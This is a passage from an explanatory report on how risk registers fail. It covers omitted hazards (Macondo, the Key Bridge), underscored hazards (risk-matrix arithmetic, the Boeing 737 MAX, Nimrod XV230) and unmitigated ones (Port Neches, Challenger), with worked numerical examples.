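Macondo also shows how one company can know about a hazard that another misses. Halliburton supplied the foamed cement meant to seal the bottom of the well, and some of its laboratory tests found the cement unstable. BP had the results of a failed test from February but did not examine them. Halliburton ran more tests in April but did not give BP any of the results before pumping the cement.

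BP could have found the February problem by reading its own files. To get the April test results, its engineers would have had to ask for them or hold back the job until Halliburton delivered them. A rule that companies must review all the documents they hold when writing a risk register would therefore catch only the February problem.

There was a similar gap within Transocean, the rig's owner, which did not tell the Deepwater Horizon crew the lessons of a recent near miss that resembled the blowout. Gas or oil had already entered the Macondo well six weeks before the blowout, and Guide then asked Transocean's rig manager, Paul Johnson, how to make the crew better at recognising hazards. Johnson asked people on the rig and replied that nobody could think of anything they were not already doing. He suggested finding someone from outside the industry.

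He may well have been right about that. Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects ships and offshore rigs, had audited Transocean in 2010 and concluded that crews "don't always know what they don't know" and probably believed they were aware of every hazard. In a workshop on their own, such crews would have produced a list with gaps and been confident in it. This is the practical case for HM Treasury's advice to combine self-assessment with a separate team, although that team would still have needed access to Halliburton's laboratory and to Transocean's other rigs.

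### The calculation nobody made: the Key Bridge

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and struck Pier 17, one of the main supports of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed and six members of a road crew died. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, announced that the bridge's owner had never assessed its vulnerability to a collision. NTSB (2025) put the risk at almost 30 times the accepted threshold for critical or essential bridges. Investigators have not reported that anyone deleted the hazard from a draft.

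The threshold comes from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), and the NTSB used the association's Method II, which estimates how often a bridge should be expected to collapse because of a ship. For each type of ship and each pier, an engineer multiplies:

- the number of ships that pass in a year
- the chance that a passing ship goes off course
- the chance that a ship off course hits the pier
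- the chance that the impact brings the bridge down

The engineer allows for any barriers around the pier, then adds up the results. For critical bridges, the total should not exceed 0.0001 a year, or one collapse in 10,000 years.

Suppose 1,000 large ships pass a bridge each year, 1 in 10,000 goes off course near it, 1 in 10 of those hits a main pier, and 3 in 10 impacts destroy the bridge. The expected frequency of collapse is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003 a year, or roughly one collapse in 330 years. These inputs are invented, but the result is 30 times the threshold of 0.0001 a year, about the same multiple as the NTSB found for the Key Bridge. WTOP (2025) reported about 15 times the threshold for Pier 17 alone, so that pier accounted for around half of the total.

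At that rate, the bridge's nearly half a century without a collapse was weak evidence of safety, like the warehouse's twenty dry years. Unlike that record, the calculation accounts for changes in shipping. If an owner reruns it when larger vessels start using the harbour, the calculated rate will rise, even though the bridge looks the same.

The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, broke no rule by not doing the calculation. Federal officials have required designers of new bridges to consider ship collisions since 1994, but Insurance Journal's *Maryland Could Have Reduced Risk of Key Bridge Collapse* (2025) explains that neither they nor AASHTO could make owners of older bridges assess the risk. ENR's *NTSB Says Key Bridge Was Vulnerable to Collapse* reports that AASHTO recommended such an assessment in 1991 and again in 2009. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said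 the authority could not supply the data needed for the calculation. An inspector who checked the bridge only against binding rules would not have reported the missing calculation.

The case fits the absent type less neatly than the insulation scheme does, but the stronger argument is still for calling it absent. Without the assessment, the owner had no score that could have been too low. The assessment would have identified the vulnerable piers and given the owner a reason to protect them. People had plainly thought about ships hitting the bridge, because there were fenders around the two central piers and four dolphins, which are free-standing barriers meant to stop or deflect a ship. One could therefore say that the owner knew of the hazard and failed to estimate its likelihood. But knowing that a ship might hit the bridge did not tell the owner whether the barriers were adequate, and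 the *Dali* missed the dolphins altogether, according to *Automotive Logistics*.

It is harder to know whether an assessment would have prevented the collapse. CBS News' *MDTA missed critical Key Bridge vulnerability assessment prior to collapse, NTSB says* quotes the NTSB's conclusion that, with an assessment, the owner would have been able to identify ways to reduce the risk. The owner would still have had to carry them out, but an assessment in 2009 would have left 15 years to do so.

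Other owners also lacked current assessments, and the NTSB recommended assessments for 68 more bridges with 30 owners in 19 states. Being on that list means only that a bridge was designed before the guidance and has no current assessment, not that it is dangerous. The Maryland Transportation Authority has since done an initial Method II study in response to the NTSB and is refining it. Possible long-term measures include dolphins and fenders.

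### How many hazards do the lists miss?

Three disasters cannot show how often hazard lists have gaps. Chemical plants should provide better evidence, because American regulations have required a process hazard analysis for certain dangerous processes since the early 1990s. In this analysis, a team systematically looks for ways the plant could release something toxic, flammable or explosive.

*Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) uses accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, where Kaszniak worked, as examples of what these analyses get wrong. Kaszniak concluded that companies were still misapplying the techniques, which left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". In this report's terms, the undetected hazards were absent and the unappreciated ones were listed but underscored. These cases show that an analysis required by law can still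 miss the hazard that leads to an accident. They cannot be used to estimate how often such analyses fail, because the board investigates accidents, and a plant that found and dealt with every hazard would be unlikely to appear in its files.

Tew and Bridges (2017) estimate in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards that arise during start-up, shutdown and maintenance of running equipment, and that fewer than about 30% of analyses address damage from causes such as corrosion and vibration. Both work for a consultancy in this field, so they have a great deal of experience but also an interest in finding other people's analyses inadequate.

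Percentages like these also depend on how hazards are counted. Suppose a plant has 40 valves, and leaving any one of them open during start-up would release gas. If a team lists only "valve left open", its coverage is 100% when hazards are counted by type and zero when each valve must be named. The percentage is meaningful only if two people would divide the plant into hazards in the same way. The test of precautions is one way to make them do so, because it requires only one entry if the same checklist protects all 40 valves.

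The direction of the estimate is more believable than its size. Teams tend to picture a plant running steadily, but during start-up and maintenance people open equipment, bypass it and stand close to it. The Macondo well blew out after drilling had finished, while the crew was closing it up. Australia's installers died while putting in insulation, but the register's only reference to physical harm concerned house fires.

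In 2025 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) listed ten common faults in these analyses, and the list suggests that incompleteness is only part of the problem. Two of the faults are poor hazard identification and failing to consider every way a plant could lose its contents. Others include missing records of earlier incidents, too few people on the team, and recommendations that nobody followed up. A company could correct the first two and still leave many of the hazards it had accurately listed unfixed.

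### Is it fair to expect a complete list?

No risk register is ever complete, surely, but whether that excuses a manager for omitting a particular hazard depends on who knew about it. Aven makes this distinction by separating events unknown to everyone from events unknown only to some.

| Missing from the record | Who knew about it beforehand | What the people keeping the record knew |
|---|---|---|
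| Electrocution of insulation installers | Manufacturers, electricians, New Zealand's authorities | Officials had received warnings, and early drafts included injury to installers |
| Collapse of the Key Bridge after a ship strike | Bridge engineers, who had a published method | The owner knew ships were a danger but had not calculated how great |
| Deaths from a blowout at Macondo | The whole drilling industry | BP knew, but the register had no place for them |
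| Unstable cement at Macondo | Halliburton's laboratory | BP held one bad result unread and lacked the later ones |

Someone knew about each of these hazards, and only the April cement results were clearly something the register writers could not have found in their own files or with a published method. In the insulation scheme, the people writing the list could not claim ignorance, because they had thought of the hazard and then lost track of it.

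The choice of cases partly explains this result. Investigators report the warnings they find, and a commission with subpoena powers and years to work will usually find some. A disaster that nobody foresaw would leave no deleted entry or ignored email, so it would not appear in a chapter on registers that omitted known hazards. We therefore cannot use the table to estimate what share of all disasters were foreseeable.

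A fairer version of the manager's defence is that officials in Canberra were hearing warnings about fraud, shortages, price rises, fire, electrocution and political embarrassment at the same time, and acting on every plausible one might have prevented them from insulating any houses. Experts also disagreed about the remedy. Australia's National Electrical and Communications Association wanted a licensed electrician to check the wiring before each installation. Ruz's association opposed making this compulsory, arguing that experienced installers already managed the danger safely. When the electricians repeated their proposal after the first death, they were told there was not enough money.

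But entering a hazard in a register only commits people to scoring it and deciding what to do, which need not be the most expensive remedy. On 9 April the department's register listed even "excessive media attention on non-compliance". The product, the tool and the way people had died were all known from New Zealand. In objecting to compulsory checks, the association also assumed that installers would be experienced, while the government was designing a scheme to bring in thousands of new ones.

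## Underscored: hazards rated too unlikely or too mild

If an organisation scores a hazard below its action threshold, its own rules allow it to do nothing about the hazard. The score may be too low because the organisation combined sound ratings in a misleading way, or because one of the ratings was wrong.

### How multiplied ratings can bury a catastrophe

Suppose a company rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, and each step up either scale means ten times as much. A likelihood of 1 means once in 1,000 years, and a likelihood of 3 means once in 10 years. A severity of 2 means one death, and a severity of 5 means 1,000 deaths. The company multiplies the two ratings, as the swimming pool supplier did, and scores two hazards:

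| Hazard | How often | Deaths | Ratings | Score | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Once in 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1 and 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 |
| B | Once in 10 years | 1 | 3 and 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.1 |

B ranks higher, although A's expected toll is ten times B's. If the action threshold is 6, the company will spend money on B and do nothing about A.

Multiplying the ratings is a mistake because ratings on such scales are already logarithms, and multiplying two quantities means adding their logarithms. A hazard with likelihood rating L and severity rating S happens 10^(L−4) times a year and kills 10^(S−2) people each time. Its expected toll is therefore 10^(L+S−6) deaths a year, which depends only on the sum of the ratings. Adding the ratings gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 5, which ranks them correctly, and the one-point gap represents the tenfold difference in their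 expected tolls.

Multiplication also consistently underrates hazards that score high on one scale and low on the other. Hazards rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, 2 and 4, 3 and 3, 4 and 2, or 5 and 1 all have an expected toll of one death a year, but their products are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. With a threshold of 8, the company would deal with the middle three but do nothing about the accident that kills 1,000 people or the minor one that happens ten times a year.

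The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for defence projects, reproduces an index from the International Maritime Organization that adds the two ratings for this reason. But Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, found that organisations most often multiply them, with no guidance on which formula to choose.

Wall argues that a score should reflect how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, as well as expected deaths. That is a reason to rank A even higher, because people who weigh outcomes this way usually mind one accident with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

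Adding likelihood and severity ratings works only if each step up either scale multiplies the likelihood or severity by the same factor, but the top rating on ESB's severity scale could mean two deaths or two hundred. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to any arithmetic on such ratings because they give only an order. Replacing "high" and "moderate" with 3 and 2 makes the arithmetic look more valid than it is.

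### What Cox showed about risk matrices

Many organisations plot their ratings on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The cells are usually coloured green for acceptable hazards, yellow for those to monitor and red for those that require action. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined which hazards such a grid can rank correctly if risk means actual likelihood multiplied by actual severity.

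One weakness of risk matrices is poor resolution. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. This is partly because each cell covers a wide range. If a cell covers frequencies from once in 100 years to once in 10 years, and tolls from 10 to 100 deaths, the expected toll inside it ranges from 0.1 to 10 deaths a year, so two hazards that differ a hundredfold can get the same colour.

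A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses an American military standard. One vehicle spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as "frequent", but the one-ounce spill is rated negligible in severity and a medium risk, while the ten-pound spill is rated a high risk. Over a week the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

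The most damaging result concerns hazards whose severity rises as their likelihood falls, which is common because large accidents tend to be rarer than small ones. Cox showed that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", meaning that a manager would do better by choosing at random. For example, suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, and a hazard is rated low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 is rated low, and its risk, the two values multiplied together, is 0.14. One with a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.09. Under these assumptions every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one, so a manager who used the matrix to decide which of the two was the greater risk would always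 be wrong.

Cox then asked what a well-designed matrix could still do. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his argument, which starts from the modest requirement that every red hazard be a larger risk than every green one. To meet it, a matrix needs a yellow cell between any red cell and any green one. Suppose a red cell and a green cell were adjacent, both covering likelihoods from 0.5 to 1, with the green one covering severities up to 0.5 and the red one covering severities above that. A green hazard with a severity of 0.45 and a likelihood of 0.95 would have a risk of 0.43, while a red hazard with 0.55 on both scales would have a risk of only 0.30.

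Cox added two more conditions. A small increase in likelihood and severity should not move a hazard straight from green to red, and cells with similar risks should, as far as possible, share a colour. Together, the three conditions require the whole bottom row and left-hand column to be green, and no cell in the next row or column can be red. On a three-by-three grid, only the top right cell can therefore be red.

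This is a problem for rare catastrophes, which belong in the bottom row. That row has to be green because it extends down to a likelihood of zero, so even its most severe cell includes hazards that will almost certainly never happen. A band labelled "once in 1,000 years or less" has the same problem, since it combines hazards expected once in 1,000 years with those expected once in a billion. Colouring its most severe cell red would overstate the risk from the rarer hazards, while colouring it green could understate the risk from the more likely ones. A designer can avoid this by adding more bands at the bottom and giving the lowest one a minimum likelihood, or by assessing catastrophic hazards separately. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a matrix as a coarse sift early in a project, but advises against relying on one alone for complex or high-consequence hazards.

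Designers often fail to meet even the modest requirement. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management* reports that most of the papers examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part II* (2024), a review of the mathematics, concludes that the existing evidence suggests risk matrices are unreliable. Taggart and Wilke (2025) observe in *Warnings based on risk matrices* that they are still widely used.

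Proofs like Cox's show that a matrix can misrank hazards, but not how often this happens in real registers, where the hazards may be far enough apart for the matrix to rank them correctly. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. Even a perfect formula would not have saved the two aircraft described below, because the people who assessed them started from ratings that were too low.

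### Where low ratings come from

A hazard can be underscored because its controls work less well than their owners believe. If each step on the likelihood scale is a factor of ten, a control that fails one time in ten lowers the score by one step. If the control fails half the time, it only halves the likelihood, so the hazard is five times as likely as the assessor thought. The error grows when controls share a weakness. Suppose a warehouse has a gas alarm and an extractor fan, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, they fail together one time in a hundred. But if power cuts cause almost all the failures of both, they fail together nearly one time in ten, and the second control adds almost no protection.

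Unlike crediting an unfinished control, placing more confidence in an existing control than the evidence supports makes a hazard underscored. In Australia's insulation register, such confidence lowered the rating for poor installation from extreme to tolerable, although the audit regime was not working until after the first death.

Some engineers build this kind of credit into the formula. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they may multiply severity and likelihood by a third rating, which is lower the easier the fault is to detect. A fault with a severity of 9 and a likelihood of 4 scores 360 if its detection rating is 10, but 72 if that rating is 2. Krisper objects that detecting a hazard does not make it less severe. The objection is too strict if an inspector finds a cracked part before it leaves the factory, because the discovery prevents the harm. But a warning light in a moving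 vehicle justifies a lower score only if the driver sees it, understands it and has time to stop.

A related mistake is to rate severity by assuming that somebody will respond well. In the chlorine example, the company could argue that the driver will smell gas and stop pumping within seconds, so the worst outcome is coughing. It would then rate the severity 1 or 2 instead of 5. A company that understands the chemistry could still make this mistake by assuming that a frightened driver in a gas cloud will find the right valve.

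Assessors can also divide a hazard into parts that each look small, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". Suppose the yearly chance of a fatal mix-up at the filling points is 1 in 50. As a single entry, it rates 3 for likelihood and scores 3 × 5 = 15. If the manager instead writes a separate entry for each of 25 haulage firms, each has a chance of about 1 in 1,250, rates 1 for likelihood and scores 5. No entry then reaches the threshold of 8, although the workers are in as much danger as before. Splitting can make sense if the parts need different plans, as with Britain's separate entries for coastal and river floods. In the warehouse, one pair of couplings would protect against mix-ups by all 25 firms' drivers, so the manager should keep one entry or add up the chances before scoring them.

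None of this requires dishonesty, but assessors often know which rating will save them trouble. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may lean, consciously or not, towards ratings that attract less scrutiny. Managers of ESB's power stations were tempted to rate hazards too high, because high ratings brought them investment. Krisper points out that in the car industry, lowering a borderline hazard from the strictest safety class to the next can halve the work of developing a product. The scale is also ambiguous. One rating covers situations that arise "a few times a year" and the next covers those that arise once a month or more, so an engineer has to decide which applies to a situation that arises eight times a year.

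### The Boeing 737 MAX: a severity that depended on the pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. All 346 people on board died. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

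Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When a sensor showed this angle was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

Boeing's engineers had considered the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple* (2019) reports that they rated it "major" for the normal flight envelope, the range of conditions in ordinary flying, on a scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A major failure could reduce the crew's control of the aircraft, remove a backup or add to the crew's workload, but it was not supposed to bring the aircraft down.

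That class depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it using the controls in the usual way, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would then immediately re-trim, adjusting the stabiliser so that they no longer had to pull on the control column, and would follow memorised procedures where necessary. Boeing expected a response within three seconds, following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, according to the final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT.

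The choice of class then determined how much further work the engineers had to do:

| Requirement | "Major" | "Hazardous" |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance per flight hour | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Not required | Required |
| Fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it | Not required | Required |
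| Readings from a second sensor | Not required | Generally needed to meet the limit |

According to KNKT, a failure mode and effects analysis could have identified the dependence on one sensor. The severity rating is just as important, because the acceptable chance of a major failure is a hundred times that of a hazardous one. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours before the Lion Air crash. At the limit for a major failure, five unwanted activations in that time would have been acceptable. At the limit for a hazardous failure, the expected number would have been 0.05. The major rating was therefore safe only if pilots recovered practically every time.

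The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but MCAS went on moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before he re-trimmed. After the second activation, he took eight seconds to re-trim. The software then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. Near the end, the force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and landed safely, but they had needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem.

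Boeing could have learnt much of this beforehand. The faulty sensor also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. In the simulator, the engineers moved the stabiliser directly without simulating the sensor fault, so their test pilots did not have to diagnose the problem amid these warnings. Engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activation, but judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would re-trim each time.

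Boeing had also changed MCAS itself, raising the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 degrees in the original design to 2.5. KNKT found that the simulator tests never included the larger movement at low speed. The NTSB reports that Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept the same hazard class. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither suggests that anyone tested the larger movement together with the alerts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities from outside the US, found that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard assessment as MCAS changed.

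Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that the standards for pilots' response times had served the industry well for decades. But a rating can comply with the rules and still be lower than the evidence supports. A joint study by the FAA and industry had warned in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". The pilots also had less information than earlier crews had about familiar systems, because their manual omitted a description of MCAS that had been in a draft.

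By the three questions set out earlier, the hazard was underscored. An entry covered the unwanted activation, but its severity class was too low given what Boeing knew about repeated activations and could have found out about the alerts. That low class required no action, so nobody ignored one.

### Nimrod XV230: a fire risk called tolerable

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe in the cross-feed, a duct that carries hot air between the engines.

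The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a set of documents meant to show that it was safe enough to fly. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team produced it, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as adviser. The work took almost four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

The Nimrod's fire risk was recorded as Hazard H73, which covered the cross-feed and an adjoining duct, and the project team classed it as "Tolerable". The review, as extracted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the risk catastrophic and plainly not tolerable. The rating must have depended on a belief that an uncontrolled fire in flight was very unlikely, since nobody could reasonably rate such a fire as mild.

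The Haddon-Cave review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence about the chance of a rare accident. If a fleet had a 1 in 50 chance each year of a fire that kills everyone on board, the risk would be intolerable, yet the fleet would still have a 55% chance of going 30 years without one. Most of the Nimrod's record also came from years when its seals and pipes were newer.

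The assumption affected how people did the work, because those who already believe an aircraft is safe tend to treat the safety case as paperwork and have little reason to look for evidence that it isn't. The review found that the project team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, did not follow its own safety plan and did not properly appoint an independent adviser to audit the result. BAE Systems had left some risks outstanding, and the team then settled them on what Haddon-Cave called an "inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis".

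Careless work makes a score unreliable, but a careless assessor could just as easily have rated the fire too high. The physical facts are better evidence that H73 was rated too low. Fuel systems can leak, and a hot, exposed pipe close to a leak can ignite the fuel. An engineer could have established both facts by examining an aircraft before any fire. Although Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case "missed the key dangers", H73 was underscored rather than absent, because the entry identified the place and the type of accident closely enough to point to the precautions, such as covering the pipe or shutting off the duct.

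### When is a low score wrong?

Anyone accused of underscoring a hazard can reply that rare events sometimes happen even when they were rated correctly. Suppose a register has 100 independent entries, each correctly rated at 1 in 200 a year. The chance that at least one occurs in a given year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, and over ten years it is more than 99%. An investigator who looks only at the hazard that occurred will therefore find a low score whether or not anyone made a mistake.

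A disaster is stronger evidence about severity than about likelihood. One crash could happen whether the chance was 1 in 200 or 1 in 20, but it is enough to disprove a claim that the malfunction behind it can at worst add to the crew's workload. To fault the rating, the investigator still has to show that the assessors could have known better at the time.

The 737 MAX shows why it helps to examine likelihood and severity separately. The case against Boeing's rating is much stronger on severity, where the engineers relied on a pilot response they had not tested under realistic conditions. On likelihood, KNKT argues that Boeing should have foreseen sensor failures because the stick shaker had activated wrongly or unexpectedly 25 times around take-off in 17 years of 737 flights. But the fleet flew more than 240 million hours in that time, so this happened about once in 10 million hours, which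 is close to the limit for a hazardous failure. KNKT also calculated a rate of one sensor failure in a million hours for the MAX, but it used only the Lion Air failure, and a rate based on the accident under investigation cannot show that an earlier estimate was wrong.

The more useful things to look for include an untested assumption, a design change made after the last assessment, and a rating that doesn't match the organisation's own scale, such as the warehouse manager's rating for the river flood. An untested assumption is useful because an investigator can often find it in the assessment itself and date it.

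Investigators can also check the credit given to controls without waiting for a disaster. Suppose the warehouse claims that an employee fails to meet only one tanker in ten. If the gate log shows that nobody met 12 of the last 30 tankers, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because at the claimed rate a result that bad would occur less than once in 10,000 such samples. Most controls are used or tested far more often than the disaster they are meant to prevent occurs, so they provide evidence much sooner.

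When the dispute is about judgement, the investigator can give the original evidence to several specialists who do not know what happened and ask them to rate the hazard. The organisation has a good defence if most of them choose the original rating, but hindsight cannot explain the difference if most rate the hazard higher. This test is difficult to run for a famous accident because any specialist will recognise it, so it works better if an organisation runs it before anything has gone wrong.

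Counting events can also test a register's ratings as a group. If 100 entries are each correctly rated at 1 in 200 a year, about five events should happen in ten years. Fifteen would be very strong evidence that the ratings as a group were too low, although it would not show which ones. This test assumes that the entries are independent, but a single storm could set off ten of them at once. It also works poorly for catastrophes, which are too rare to count. Krisper adds that the event may come years after the assessment, when the assessors have left the company, and that organisations seldom go back to check.

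For that reason, the explanation beside a score can be more useful than the score. If an entry says "likelihood 1, because the site has stayed dry for twenty years", a later reader with the flood map can see the mistake, which would be hard to spot from "likelihood 1" alone.

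## Unmitigated: hazards listed correctly and left in place

A score above the action threshold obliges an organisation to do something, but somebody still has to pay for the work, carry it out and check it. In the flood example, the warehouse company scored the river correctly at 15 and knew that racks would keep the chlorine tablets dry. The tablets could still have been on the floor in November for any of these reasons:

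| How the action fails | What happens to the racks | Status in the register |
|---|---|---|
| No money | Head office agrees that the site needs them but provides no budget | Open |
| No owner with authority | The entry belongs to a manager who cannot buy them | Open |
| Repeated deferral | The due date moves from June to September, then to December | Open |
| Waiver | A director signs an exemption for the site | Accepted |
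| Closure on paper | The racks arrive, stay in their packaging, and nobody goes to look | Closed |

An open entry can be a stalled job or one that is on track, and a reader needs the budget and the earlier due dates to tell which. A waiver at least has a signature and a date. An entry closed only on paper is the most misleading, because work that nobody did has the same status as work done well.

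### Port Neches: a monthly job that nobody did

TPC Group's plant in Port Neches, Texas, produced butadiene, a highly flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. When butadiene reacts with oxygen, it can form a hard white solid called popcorn polymer, which grows faster and faster and can eventually burst a pipe. The polymer grows mostly in dead legs, stretches of pipe with little or no flow.

In 2016 a process hazard analysis of the butadiene unit recommended flushing the piping around out-of-service equipment every month. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2022) found that the plant never did this. In 2019 the plant took a pump out of service for several months, which turned the pipe leading to it into a dead leg. Polymer grew there until the pipe ruptured on 27 November, and the escaping butadiene exploded. Authorities ordered everyone within four miles to leave, and fires burned for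 more than a month. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023) puts the damage at $450 million on site and $153 million off site.

The plant also had a written procedure for dead legs. It required workers to inject a chemical that stops the polymer growing, run the pump monthly to flush the line, or both. The Department of Justice charged in *United States of America v. TPC Group LLC* (2024) that the company knowingly failed to follow this procedure, and TPC pleaded guilty. The department said that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion, which injured five people. The company agreed to pay more than $30 million in fines and penalties and to spend about $80 million on safety improvements.

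Someone who read only the plant's documents in 2019 would have found the hazard, a recommended action and a procedure in force. They would have discovered the failure only by asking for the record of the last flush or by comparing the list of idle pumps with the list of treated pipes.

The official findings do not explain why nobody flushed the pipe. The insurance broker Marsh attributes the decision partly to cost and to a belief that polymer was unlikely to build up, but gives no source. If Marsh is right, somebody informally lowered the hazard's rating without changing the written recommendation. The hazard would still count as unmitigated, because that label depends on the written recommendation, but the remedy would have to include a rule requiring anyone who disagrees with a recommendation to record why.

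CSB also found that the dead-leg procedure had not identified every temporary dead leg, including the one that ruptured, so that pipe was absent from one of the plant's lists. But the 2016 recommendation applied to piping around any out-of-service equipment, which made its precaution the right one for this pipe even though the recommendation did not name it.

Besides flushing, the unit lacked emergency valves that operators could close remotely, and the company's policies did not lead staff to shut the unit down when polymer levels became very high. CSB recommended that TPC look for dead legs in the plant itself as well as on the drawings, and check at least once a year that staff were carrying out the new programme.

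### Challenger: an exemption for the booster joint

NASA formally accepted a hazard in the space shuttle's booster rockets and recorded the decision, whereas nobody at Port Neches formally decided to accept the hazard there.

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, concluded in its 1986 report that hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster. Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second as a backup in case the first failed. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint tighter, but tests in 1977 had shown that the joint opened slightly instead, so the second ring could lose contact with the metal.

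The commission traced how the joint moved through the critical items list:

| Date | What NASA recorded |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | Category 1R: failure could destroy the vehicle, but the part has a backup |
| December 1982 | Category 1: failure could destroy the vehicle, and the backup may not work |
| March 1983 | A waiver exempts the joint from the rule that such parts must have a backup |
| July 1985 | A launch constraint: managers must resolve the O-ring problem, or formally set it aside, before each flight |
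| 23 January 1986 | An entry in the problem-tracking system marks the O-ring problem as closed |

The 1982 change shows a risk record working properly. Engineers had evidence that the second ring was unreliable, and NASA moved the joint to the more serious category. The rule about backups then required action, but the waiver exempted this joint.

A waiver can be reasonable, because no designer can provide a spare for every part. A shuttle, for example, had only one pair of wings. A signed waiver also records who accepted the risk and why. But those reasons can become outdated. Hot gas damaged an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and such damage became frequent from 1984. On a flight in April 1985, gas got past the first ring in a nozzle joint and eroded the second, which was direct evidence that both seals could be in danger on the same flight.

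NASA responded by imposing the launch constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived it six consecutive times before *Challenger*'s last flight. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. A waiver is supposed to make someone with enough authority take responsibility for a risk, but here the manager whose project had the problem granted the waivers himself. NASA's rules required staff to report such a constraint to the next level of management, and they did not.

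The closure in January 1986 was a separate failure. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, was working on a better joint but had asked in December to have the problem removed from the list of open items. Someone marked it closed five days before the launch, with no new joint ready to fly. Mulloy told the commission that the closure was a mistake. It probably did not change the outcome, since Mulloy was already waiving the constraint, but it shows how an unsolved problem can drop off a register when staff count a planned fix as a completed one.

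The critical items list sorted parts by the consequences of failure and whether they had a backup, and the joint's final category was right on both points. That category triggered the rule without any estimate of likelihood. One could still argue that NASA underscored the hazard. In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman described estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to an indefensible 1 in 100,000 from management.

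The morning of the launch was cold, and the entry did not mention cold. Thiokol's engineers had argued the night before that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal, and their managers had overruled them. The omission complicates the case only slightly, because the entry did point to the main precaution, a joint that stays closed under pressure. When the shuttle returned to flight in 1988, its boosters had a joint of that kind, with a third O-ring and heaters.

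### Kerr County: nine years of trying to buy a warning system

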